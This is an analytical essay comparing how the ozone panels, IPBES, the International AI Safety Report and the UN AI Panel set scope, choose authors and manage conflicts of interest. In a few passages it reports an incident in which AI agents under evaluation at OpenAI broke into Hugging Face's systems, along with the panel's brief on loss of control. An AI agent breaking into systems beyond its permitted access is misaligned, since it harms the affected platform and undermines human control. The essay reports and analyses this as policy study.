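# Designing international scientific assessments of AI: lessons from the ozone and biodiversity panels

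## The bodies compared and what makes an assessment trusted

A scientific assessment is an organised expert judgement of what existing research shows about a problem that somebody has to make a decision about. The UN has sponsored such assessments since at least 1955, when the General Assembly created a committee to evaluate the effects of atomic radiation (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, 2025). Governments have since set up similar bodies for climate change, the ozone layer and biodiversity. Two international assessments now cover artificial intelligence. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in November 2023, and the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) in 2025.

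Both AI assessments are too young to have much of a record. The ozone and biodiversity bodies have longer records, and comparing them is useful because their founders made different decisions about who chooses the subject, who writes, whether governments may change the text, and what happens when the experts disagree.

### Assessment, research, advice and negotiation

The biodiversity body is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). In its guide for authors, IPBES describes an assessment as a review and synthesis of available knowledge, together with analysis and expert judgement. An ordinary literature review can leave out the judgement, but in an assessment experts have to decide what several hundred studies of uneven quality show together, and how confident a minister should be in the result.

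IPBES authors may re-analyse existing data and models to answer a specific question, but they do no primary research. The UN AI Panel has a similar remit. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, directs it to synthesise and analyse existing research. If nobody has tested whether a particular AI model can plan a cyberattack, the panel can report the gap but would not run the test itself.

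Crimmins, Avery and colleagues (2025), in *Innovations in the climate assessment development process*, give several reasons for an international process, drawn from environmental work. Some threats build up over long periods and large areas, so people without specialist training are badly placed to notice them. The response usually needs many governments, which will want the uncertainty narrowed before they act. Crimmins and colleagues also hold that an assessment is better understood as a social process than as a report, since it brings together experts who would otherwise not work together and connects them with policymakers. If that is right, part of an assessment's value lies in who took part, so picking good authors and leaving them alone is not enough.

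Assessors are not supposed to give policy advice. *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a handbook from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) for delegates and new panel members, says that the ozone treaty's technology experts present information relevant to policy but do not recommend policy or judge the merit of national plans. They can tell governments that a substitute for a harmful refrigerant exists and what it costs, but governments decide whether to ban the harmful one. The original terms of reference for the ozone reviews, which UNEP also publishes, similarly separated assessment from advice by having a working group of the parties (the states bound by the treaty) draft recommendations.

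The UN's *FAQ* on its new AI panel contrasts it with the earlier High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that gave the Secretary-General policy advice, including the 2024 proposal to create a scientific panel. The new panel is a standing body that assesses evidence without prescribing what to do.

Negotiators speak for their governments and bargain over what states will do, whereas members of the ozone technology panel and of the UN AI Panel serve in a personal capacity. But assessments can also involve negotiation. At IPBES and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers, the short document that states an assessment's main findings, and they may bargain a good deal over its wording.

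### The ozone panels

The ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere rich in ozone gas, absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, a form of ultraviolet radiation that damages living tissue. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, drift up to this layer, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. According to an early UNEP working paper, a 1 per cent loss of ozone may increase non-melanoma skin cancer by 3 per cent and is likely to harm eyes, immune systems, plants and aquatic life.

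According to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018), American scientists drew attention to ozone depletion in 1974, and political negotiations began in 1981. Governments adopted a first treaty, the Vienna Convention, in 1985. The discovery of the Antarctic "ozone hole" that year, and the press coverage of it, pushed them to adopt the stricter Montreal Protocol in 1987.

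The ozone panels have their legal basis in Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol. Since 1990, the parties have had to assess their control measures at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least one year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. The experts therefore report shortly before a review that the parties are legally bound to carry out.

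The first Meeting of the Parties endorsed the panels in 1989. There were four at the start, but the parties soon merged the technical and economic ones, which left three:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) covers the state of the ozone layer and related atmospheric science, including the links between ozone and climate. Hundreds of scientists take part.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) covers what ozone loss does to human health and the environment. Its members work mainly in photobiology and photochemistry, the study of how light acts on organisms and on chemicals.
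- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers the substitutes for controlled substances, alternative technologies, production, consumption and emissions.

TEAP has the most elaborate structure. Many of its roughly 18 to 22 members also co-chair its five technical options committees, which have about 20 experts each. The committees are organized around the industries that used the chemicals: foams; fire suppression; methyl bromide, a fumigant; medical uses and chemicals; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. TEAP can appoint a temporary task force, normally for no more than a year, to answer a one-off question from the parties that the committees cannot handle alone. *Assessment Panels*, an archived page of the treaty's secretariat, lists major assessments from 1989, 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2002, and TEAP also produces a progress report every year.

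### IPBES

Governments founded IPBES at a meeting in Panama City in April 2012, modeling it on the IPCC and an earlier UN study of ecosystems. Its legal basis is the text that the meeting adopted, which IPBES (2020) includes among its rules of procedure. It belongs to no single treaty, and any UN member state may join.

Three organs run IPBES. The Plenary, the meeting of all member governments, adopts the work programme, approves the budget and decides how IPBES scopes and approves its reports. A Bureau of ten officers (a chair, four vice-chairs and five others) oversees administration. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel oversees the science, manages peer review and selects the authors, who are unpaid. It has 25 members, initially five from each of the five UN regions. Voluntary contributions to a trust fund finance IPBES, and donors may not earmark them for particular activities.

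IPBES has a broader job than the ozone panels. Besides assessing knowledge, it promotes policy tools, helps countries build expertise and encourages research to fill gaps, though under its founding text it should not undertake new research itself. It also draws on indigenous and local knowledge alongside published science. Its assessments may be global or regional, or they may cover a theme such as pollination or invasive species, or methods such as the use of scenarios and models. Each takes two to three years, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), and consists of a summary for policymakers of 10 to 20 pages and a technical report of several hundred.

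### The International AI Safety Report

This assessment has the weakest legal basis of the four, as it rests on no treaty or UN resolution. The countries at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, backed the idea, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on how the process runs, commits the assessment to openness, transparency, a range of expertise and evidence-based evaluation. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

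The International AI Safety Report has only a chair, a group of writers and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second full edition, had more than 100 contributing experts, and its panel had nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It covers the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) and how to make these systems safe. The panel gave advice, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

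### The UN AI Panel

The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The panel covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected as co-chairs Bengio, who therefore leads both AI assessments, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. A secretariat from several UN bodies supports the work but does not direct it, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

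The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must produce one summary report a year for the General Assembly, which it presents at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the same resolution created for governments and other interested groups. It may also issue short thematic briefs. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. The report covers seven domains, including the science of AI, economics, human rights and child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

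The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and dealt with an incident that summer. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) being evaluated at the company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping this incident is no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents. It also judged that people had neglected basic cybersecurity practices. The panel's mandate to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" allows it to publish findings like these, which are not formally recommendations but which a reader could easily turn into them.

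### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Much of the writing on assessments uses three terms, salience, credibility and legitimacy, to explain why users accept some assessments and ignore others. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) set them out in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, and a 2003 article by the same research group, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, made them more widely known. The definitions are roughly as follows.

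**Credibility** is whether a user thinks the information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they judge it by who took part, which organisation backs the work, and whether that organisation has been right before.

**Relevance**, which Cash and colleagues call salience, means that the information bears on a choice the user faces. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Information can also lack relevance if it arrives too early or too late, or is at the wrong scale.

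**Legitimacy** is whether the user thinks the process was fair: unbiased, and attentive to the interests and circumstances of the people it affects.

All three are perceptions, so one government can find a report credible while another distrusts it. Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment that falls below a threshold on any one of them with an important audience will probably have little effect on that audience, however well it does on the other two. The IPCC had this problem in its early years, when participants from developing countries began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Better climate models would not have answered their complaint, which was about fairness.

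The three can also conflict. Keeping governments out of the choice of questions helps credibility by protecting scientists from the suspicion of political steering, but scientists may then answer questions that no government has asked. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large survey from the 1990s intended mainly for the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention. The parties had little interest in the questions that the assessors had chosen, and largely ignored the result. The founders of IPBES instead had it respond to requests from governments, under priorities that the Plenary sets. This improves relevance at some risk to credibility because, as Velasco and colleagues point out, government involvement may shape the priorities or rule out certain ways of framing a problem.

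IPBES is more optimistic about government involvement than Cash and colleagues are. According to its guide, involving governments in starting, scoping, reviewing and adopting a report promotes all three qualities "at policy level". Cash and colleagues warn that bringing in decision-makers can lower credibility if the science then looks politically biased. Both can be true, because officials who helped shape a text may trust it more, while scientists who watched them do it may trust it less.

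The framework's original evidence is a literature review, a series of workshops and case studies of four subjects: water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. None of the four is much like a contest between rival powers over a strategic technology. Cash and colleagues also say that they have found no formula for balancing the three qualities. The framework is good for diagnosing what went wrong with an assessment but less good for predicting whether a new one will work.

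Governments sometimes reject assessments for reasons other than flawed design. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, but the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final product, which criticised industrial farming. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to divergent economic interests and entrenched policy positions. Andresen and colleagues similarly conclude from six environmental regimes that the design of a scientific committee matters but is seldom decisive, and that strong political conflict usually has more influence.

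With that caution, the same tensions are already visible in AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026), Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility fragile and warns that institutions that lose it wither. Another tension is between legitimacy and timeliness, which is part of relevance. The AI Safety Report's interim version was ready six months after the Bletchley summit, but its advisers came from only about 30 countries. The UN AI Panel can claim a mandate from the whole General Assembly, but its first report came about 21 months after the agreement in principle in September 2024. *From Launch to Legacy*, a 2026 article on the UN's new panel for chemicals, waste and pollution, finds similar tensions there, between independence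 and political oversight and between timeliness and rigour.

On paper, the four bodies divide the work like this:

| Body | Who commissions | Who writes | Who approves | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone panels | The parties to the Montreal Protocol | SAP, EEAP, and TEAP with its committees | The panels themselves | At least every four years; TEAP also reports yearly |
| IPBES | The Plenary | Volunteer experts whom the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel selects | The Plenary | No single cycle; two to three years per assessment |
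| AI Safety Report | The UK government, with a mandate from the Bletchley summit | More than 100 experts under Bengio | The chair and writers | About once a year so far |
| UN AI Panel | The UN General Assembly | The panel's 40 members | The panel itself | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between |

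## Scope and who sets it

Setting the scope of an assessment means choosing its questions and how broad a subject they cover, which might be one family of chemicals or all life on Earth. The founders also have to decide whether the experts may judge policy options or only describe them. A panel with a narrow subject can have a strong mandate. For example, the ozone panels deal with one layer of the atmosphere, yet one of them advises governments on which farmers should get an exemption. The UN AI Panel covers an enormous subject but may not prescribe anything.

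### How the parties put questions to the ozone panels

Before each four-year round, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agree on a list of what they want to know. In the current list, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/3*, they request reports by 31 December 2026 for consideration in 2027. Some items are general, such as the state of the ozone layer and its likely future. Others are specific tasks. For example, the parties want the Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) to compare emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements with emissions estimated from reported information, and to explain any discrepancy, which may point to an unknown source.

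The list also helps explain why there are three panels. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which is very persistent and collects in water. The parties ask EEAP how such substances accumulate and what harm they do, SAP how abundant they are and where they come from, and TEAP how new rules on persistent chemicals could affect the choice of substitutes. An atmospheric chemist has no special knowledge of which substitutes a refrigerator manufacturer can use. The split probably also keeps arguments about the cost of substitutes separate from findings about the ozone layer. It creates a coordination problem, so the parties tell the panels to exchange information as they write. The panels also produce a joint synthesis, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2023) published for the last round.

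The parties also ask questions between rounds. In 2021 they asked the panels what it would take to monitor the atmosphere in regions with little or no capacity to do so, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–29 October 2021* (2021). A year later they commissioned a study of how much money the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, would need for 2024 to 2026. IISD reported that this decision allowed TEAP to set up a task force on the subject.

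The list is a minimum, because the experts can also raise subjects themselves. The parties ask all three panels to report any significant development, and they ask SAP to identify any other issue relevant to the ozone treaties.

The parties have used this system to take up a contentious subject, stratospheric aerosol injection, which is a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In March 2019 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission a general assessment of geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), but withdrew the proposal after the United States, Saudi Arabia and others opposed it. That November the parties to the Montreal Protocol set the subjects for the 2022 reports in *Decision XXXI/2* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), which asked SAP to cover research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth and its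 potential effects on the ozone layer. *Montreal Protocol Scientific Assessment Panel*, a page by the advocacy group SilverLining, records support from several countries, including the United States, and no objections.

SAP's question was much narrower than the Swiss one, because the panel had to assess what injection might do to ozone and could leave aside whether anybody should try it. Its 2022 report was the first SAP assessment to examine the technique, according to the news site Common Dreams, and it raised possible side effects such as a deeper Antarctic ozone hole. In response, the parties noted in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/4* how limited the science was and asked SAP to keep them informed. For 2026, they have added rockets, satellites and supersonic aircraft to the topics SAP is to cover.

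The Swiss proposal also touched on how to govern geoengineering, so breadth may not be the only reason it failed. Still, governments that could not agree to study geoengineering in general did agree to study its effect on something they had already promised to protect.

### Recommending on exemptions

TEAP goes beyond description. The fumigant methyl bromide kills pests in soil but also destroys ozone. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, but a country may ask for a "critical-use" exemption. The parties set the test for this exemption in Decision IX/6 in 1997. A use is critical only if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. The country must also be working on alternatives and keeping its use and emissions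 to a minimum.

In 2018, for example, Australia asked for about 29 tonnes of methyl bromide to treat soil at its strawberry nurseries in 2020. The nurseries grow runners, the young plants that fruit farmers buy, and one diseased batch can infect many farms. TEAP's methyl bromide committee had to judge whether any alternative would control soil disease well enough under local conditions, and whether the nurseries were using more than they needed. The committee issues an interim recommendation around the middle of the year, and the country can respond with more data before the final one. The committee recommended the full amount for Australia, and the parties granted it that November. In the same round, it recommended less than Argentina had requested for tomatoes and strawberries, because growers who cover the soil with less permeable plastic film can use a lower dose.

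This is compatible with the rule in TEAP's handbook against recommending policy only because the parties made the main value judgement in 1997, when they wrote the test, and make the final decision on each request. The experts apply the test. They still have some discretion, since people can disagree about what is "economically feasible" or how much disruption is "significant", and some TEAP experts work in the industries concerned. But the parties get an answer they can act on at their annual meeting.

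No treaty defines an acceptable level of risk from an AI model, so a panel that recommended for or against releasing a particular system would have to set that level itself before judging the system against it.

### How an IPBES assessment gets its scope

IPBES serves no single treaty, so it takes requests from governments and the governing bodies of several environmental treaties. UN agencies and other organisations can add suggestions. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel and the Bureau prioritise these, and the Plenary decides which to take up. Normally the Plenary asks experts to prepare a scoping document, which sets out the purpose, chapters, timetable and cost of an assessment, and decides at a later session whether to go ahead.

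The first thematic assessment, on pollinators and food production, followed a faster process. IPBES gathered requests in 2013, and the Plenary approved the scope along with the first work programme that December in Antalya, Turkey. The outline had six chapters, including ones on economic value, indigenous and local knowledge, and possible responses. The authors wrote and revised drafts over the next two years. In February 2016, the Plenary accepted the chapters in Kuala Lumpur and approved the summary for policymakers after governments had negotiated changes to its wording.

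Because the Plenary had asked for a chapter on responses, the authors could discuss policy within their mandate. They reported evidence that neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides, harm wild bees under field conditions, but found the evidence on honeybee colonies mixed. They listed ways to reduce pesticide exposure and left decisions about bans to governments.

Governments therefore control the start and end of an IPBES assessment, and its authors have considerable freedom in between. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) see an advantage in this arrangement, since IPBES can form and dissolve expert groups as demand changes, whereas the IPCC's are fixed. They also report that it makes the work less consistent and less relevant to policy, and cite a 2019 review which suggested that IPBES needed to do more to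 feed into policy, even though its assessments begin with requests from governments. Velasco and colleagues add that IPBES's broad scope includes politically sensitive matters such as land rights, where consensus is harder.

### The dispute over "nature's contributions to people"

An approved outline doesn't settle which concepts the experts will use, and at IPBES this led to a public quarrel. Since the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, the UN study that came before IPBES, most researchers had described what people get from nature as "ecosystem services", a phrase that is part of IPBES's own name. In 2018 Sandra Díaz, a co-chair of the IPBES global assessment, and colleagues proposed a different central concept in *Assessing nature's contributions to people*, published in the journal *Science*. The new concept covers everything that living nature contributes to people's quality of life, including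 good contributions such as pollination and bad ones such as disease.

Díaz and colleagues argued that natural science and economics had dominated work on ecosystem services, which had largely failed to draw in other social sciences or the views of indigenous peoples. The older scheme treated culture as a separate type of service, whereas the new one treats it as affecting how people see all of nature's contributions. Food, for example, provides calories but also has symbolic meaning. For global comparison, the new scheme has 18 categories in three overlapping groups: material, non-material and regulating (such as the control of floods). For local work, assessors may instead use the categories of the people who live there.

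Several leading researchers on ecosystem services objected. Rudolf de Groot, Robert Costanza and others replied in *Science* that ecosystem services were already nature's contributions to people, so the new term mostly renamed an existing idea. Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, gave five reasons in an editorial why that journal would have rejected the article. Jasper Kenter made a different objection, arguing that assessors should put people's values at the centre instead of nature's contributions. Garry Peterson and colleagues thought IPBES should accommodate both vocabularies.

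The choice of categories affects what an assessment can find. A main finding of the 2019 IPBES global assessment was that 14 of the 18 categories of contributions had declined since 1970. A different list would have given a different count from the same studies. Both sides of the dispute had a fair point, and more data would not have settled it. The critics stressed continuity with the older ecosystem services, and many of the 18 categories do correspond closely to them. Díaz and colleagues were concerned with legitimacy, because a community that does not think of a forest as a provider of services may not recognise itself in a report that describes forests that way.

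### The remits of the two AI assessments

Pouget and colleagues, who reviewed the interim edition of the AI Safety Report, called its focus on general-purpose AI intentionally narrow. The report left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people, and it dealt with risks, though many countries care at least as much about benefits. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel recorded a brief dissent, calling the general tone "excessively negative". The Bletchley countries supported the general subject, but the British government alone set the procedures and gave the chair full editorial control.

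Governments negotiated the UN AI Panel's remit for about seven months, and the drafts show what they added and removed. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised early consultations, gave the panel a broad role in which it would assess opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks, scan for future developments, issue early warnings and start targeted research on gaps in countries' capacity. The paper did not exclude military AI.

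The first full draft, in March 2025, dropped horizon scanning and early warnings but asked the panel to identify "model biases". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which represents businesses, asked what "model biases" meant and wanted the text to rule out new research. It also asked how the UN would avoid duplicating or contradicting the scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office. The final text omits "model biases" and limits the panel to existing research.

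The drafts also changed who would guide the work. The March draft had the panel's own experts define the research areas. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary of the May version by the civil-society project CADE, describes a "Plenary on AI" that would elect half of the committee appointing the panel's members. This plenary was the closest the drafts came to the IPBES model, but governments did not adopt it. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted a modest channel through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, but the Global North fervently opposed any such channel. Governments eventually adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution, which does not define how the panel should set its rules of procedure.

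In practice, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chooses its own questions. Under the resolution, its co-chairs meet the UN General Assembly up to twice a year to report on the work and hear views. The panel says in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, but the resolution has no procedure for setting them. A minister with an urgent question about AI can raise it in a debate, with no assurance that the panel will take it up, whereas a party to the Montreal Protocol can get a question onto a list that the protocol's assessment panels have to answer.

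### The non-military limit

The limit to non-military AI was added late in the negotiations. Digital Watch, an observatory that followed the talks, identifies it as an addition in the draft of 24 June 2025 (*Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*), and it stayed in the final text. States discuss military AI in other forums. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York during 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026.

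The limit is easy to apply to an autonomous weapon but much harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because a bank, a criminal or an army can use the same model to find flaws in software. The panel has dealt with this by looking at who uses a technology. It treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain, but lists the same misuse by non-state actors among the gaps in the evidence. The panel can therefore tell governments how far AI might help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not how far it might help a state weapons programme.

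This is a serious omission for an assessment meant to be credible to rival powers, because military advantage is a large part of why they are rivals. It may also have been unavoidable. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and the major military powers would be very unlikely to accept a UN body with a mandate to examine their AI weapons. The panel can still assess the capabilities of commercial models, which armed forces also use, so governments can draw some of the military conclusions themselves.

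### Relevant but not prescriptive

The UN AI Panel has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula close to the one the IPCC uses. "Independent testing finds faults that developers miss" would clearly be a finding, and "governments should require independent testing" would clearly be a prescription. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as a statement that calls a measure promising, or a list of three options that leaves out a fourth.

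Some bodies avoid the problem by staying away from policy. The UN's committee on atomic radiation evaluates doses and effects and leaves safety standards to others. Velasco and colleagues note that its mandate also excludes economic effects, technological benefits and policy options. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this model would suit AI, which changes faster than radiation science and is much more closely tied to economic and security interests. The AI Safety Report takes a middle course. Bengio and colleagues exclude policy recommendations from the scope of the 2026 edition but describe how developers and governments manage risk and what makes this difficult.

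The UN AI Panel has been less consistent. Its *Preliminary Report* calls platforms for dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option". Neither phrase is formally a recommendation, but the panel was writing for the UN's member states about a role for the UN, and a government that distrusts the UN could reasonably read this as advocacy.

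The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more careful in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, without choosing among them. A minister who does not know what other industries do can learn from this and still make the choice. IPBES handled pesticides in much the same way.

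### Salvaggio's objection to the panel's definition of AI

The AI assessments have also faced a dispute about framing. The UN AI Panel's *Preliminary Report* describes AI systems as machine systems that, "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and that learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this description leaves out the people who build such systems.

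Salvaggio's argument rests on a comparison of official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is designed to operate with some autonomy. The OECD removed both references to human choice in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design but not the one to objectives, and the UN AI Panel's definition includes neither. Salvaggio thinks that such a definition directs attention to what a system can do and away from who decided that it should do it, and that policies based on the report will also overlook who made that decision. Salvaggio also attributes the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, and argues that warnings of this kind help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

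The textual comparison is sound, and words like "perceive" and "experience" do suggest an agent more than a product. The effects of this wording are less certain. The definition did not stop the panel from attributing harm primarily to "design and deployment decisions", in a line Salvaggio quotes from the same report. Much of the shift in wording also happened before the panel existed, in definitions that Bengio did not write. The claim about Bengio's influence is speculation, since 40 experts from very different fields signed the text.

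A definition that concentrates on behaviour also has a practical advantage. In the incident that the panel examined in September, no human directed the agents' individual steps, so an account limited to human intentions would miss much of what happened. But a company had trained those agents and chosen the conditions of the test, and a definition could easily mention both the behaviour and the developers.

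### One assessment or two

In August 2024, when the UN panel had only been proposed in a draft, Pouget and colleagues made the best-known proposal for dividing up the subject. They recommended two reports by separate institutions. Their paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative had held that July.

Pouget and colleagues argue that a report only on the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the benefits, including many low-income countries, China and France. A broader report might win these countries over, but it would be slower and give governments more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk. Speed and technical depth also call for independent scientists, while political acceptance calls for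 involving governments in the drafting. Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single process can meet all these needs.

The paper therefore proposes that the UN run a broad assessment of benefits and risks on the IPCC model, with governments closely involved and a cycle of several years. A separate group of independent academics would report on advanced AI at least once a year. Governments would have little say in this report beyond, for example, endorsing its questions. The report would need a permanent host, and the paper considers the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, but finds no perfect candidate. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own work.

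Pouget and colleagues raise several of the objections themselves. They note that later bodies built on the IPCC model have not had the same influence, and that the IPCC has become more politicised. They warn that if the UN relied too heavily on one outside report, states that had no part in it might reject the result. They also concede that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. The ICC's worry about conflicting conclusions applies here too, because a government with two reports can cite whichever is more convenient. A broad UN report also needs the main powers to accept the UN's role, and the United States has objected to that role.

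The Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative (2025), one of the two organisations behind the workshop, proposed a different design in a white paper on the UN panel's mandate. The design has a single panel with separate working groups, including one on capabilities and risks. This resembles the ozone arrangement, in which specialists answer different questions for the same governments. It avoids competing reports, but a dispute in one group could delay or discredit the others.

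Governments ended up with two assessments that differ slightly from the two in the proposal. The AI Safety Report has continued as the narrow one. The UN AI Panel is the broad one, but its members write independently of governments and report every year. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this kind of purely scientist-led process at the UN, which they feared could dilute the content on AI risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving member states.

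So far there is little sign that the panel's attention to advanced AI risk has been diluted. In July 2026 it named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely subjects for its thematic briefs, but after the Hugging Face incident it wrote about loss of control instead, a subject central to advanced AI risk. A panel that needed a plenary's approval for each new subject would have found it hard to make that change within a few weeks. The fear that the panel lacks legitimacy because governments did not choose its questions is harder to test, since no government has yet had to do anything burdensome in response to its answers. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of reference in its 2027 review, the obvious time to add a formal way to request subjects.

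The two assessments are also less separate than the proposal intended, since Bengio leads both. The UN AI Panel cites the AI Safety Report for one of its main points, that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which they must act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Using the earlier report is sensible and roughly what Pouget and colleagues had in mind, but governments should not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

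## Choosing authors and managing their interests

Bengio heads both AI assessments, which is an extreme case of a common difficulty. Technical subjects often have few leading experts, and many of them work for, advise or take money from someone with a stake in the findings. The founders of an assessment can exclude these experts and lose their knowledge, or include them and try to limit the effect of their interests. TEAP, IPBES and the UN AI Panel all include them, but some of their rules are much stricter than others.

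### How governments fill TEAP

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* allows only parties to the Montreal Protocol to nominate members of the panel (TEAP). The Meeting of the Parties then appoints them for up to four years. TEAP's co-chairs may look for candidates themselves, but a candidate's government has to agree. Members may work for a government but may not currently represent it under the treaty. They may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups.

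The parties want about half of the experts on TEAP and its committees to come from developing countries. To help governments nominate the right people, TEAP publishes a table of the expertise it has and needs, and updates it at least once a year. Joining a committee is easier, since its co-chairs appoint members after consulting TEAP and each person's government.

Terms are renewable. In one decision, reproduced in the UN treaty database InforMEA, the parties reappointed TEAP co-chairs from Colombia and the United Kingdom for four more years each.

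### Why TEAP has engineers from the regulated industries

TEAP needs people who know whether a substitute works in a factory. In the late 1980s, many of them worked for the companies that made or used the harmful chemicals. Electronics manufacturers, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113. An atmospheric chemist could tell governments what CFC-113 did to ozone, but probably not whether a different cleaner would leave a residue that ruined the circuit.

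Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the industry experts both reported which cuts were feasible and found further cuts by working on technical problems together. Their work helped the parties tighten the treaty, and the tighter controls gave more companies a reason to send their engineers. Penelope Canan and Nancy Reichman, two sociologists who studied TEAP's members for *Ozone Connections* (2002), put more weight on personal relationships, arguing that trust between particular engineers and officials helped solutions spread.

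Once governments had decided to phase out CFCs, companies that used them had more to gain from learning about substitutes than from denying that any existed. Experts from rival firms also sat on the same committees, so if an engineer called a change impossible, a competitor who had already made it might contradict them.

These conditions don't hold everywhere, even within TEAP. An expert who works with strawberry growers may benefit if the methyl bromide committee finds no feasible alternative, because the growers can then keep their exemption.

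### Disclosure and recusal at TEAP

In addition to relying on good incentives, the parties adopted a code of conduct and conflict-of-interest guidelines in 2012, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. They had previously asked TEAP to revise its draft rules on recusal (stepping aside from a subject) in light of other international bodies' practices.

The guidelines define a conflict of interest as a current interest that, in the opinion of a reasonable person, significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives somebody an unfair advantage, or appears to. The interests of a partner or dependant also count. Strong opinions do not, and the parties expect TEAP to balance people with different views instead. Past interests don't count if they can no longer affect the work. A pending job application is a conflict, unlike the possibility of applying one day.

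Members declare their interests every year and report any material change within 30 days. These interests include jobs, consultancies, shares, patents, research grants and advice to governments on the treaty. Members must also declare who pays for their work on the panel. They may withhold information that is commercially confidential or relates to national security, but they must declare that they are withholding it and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

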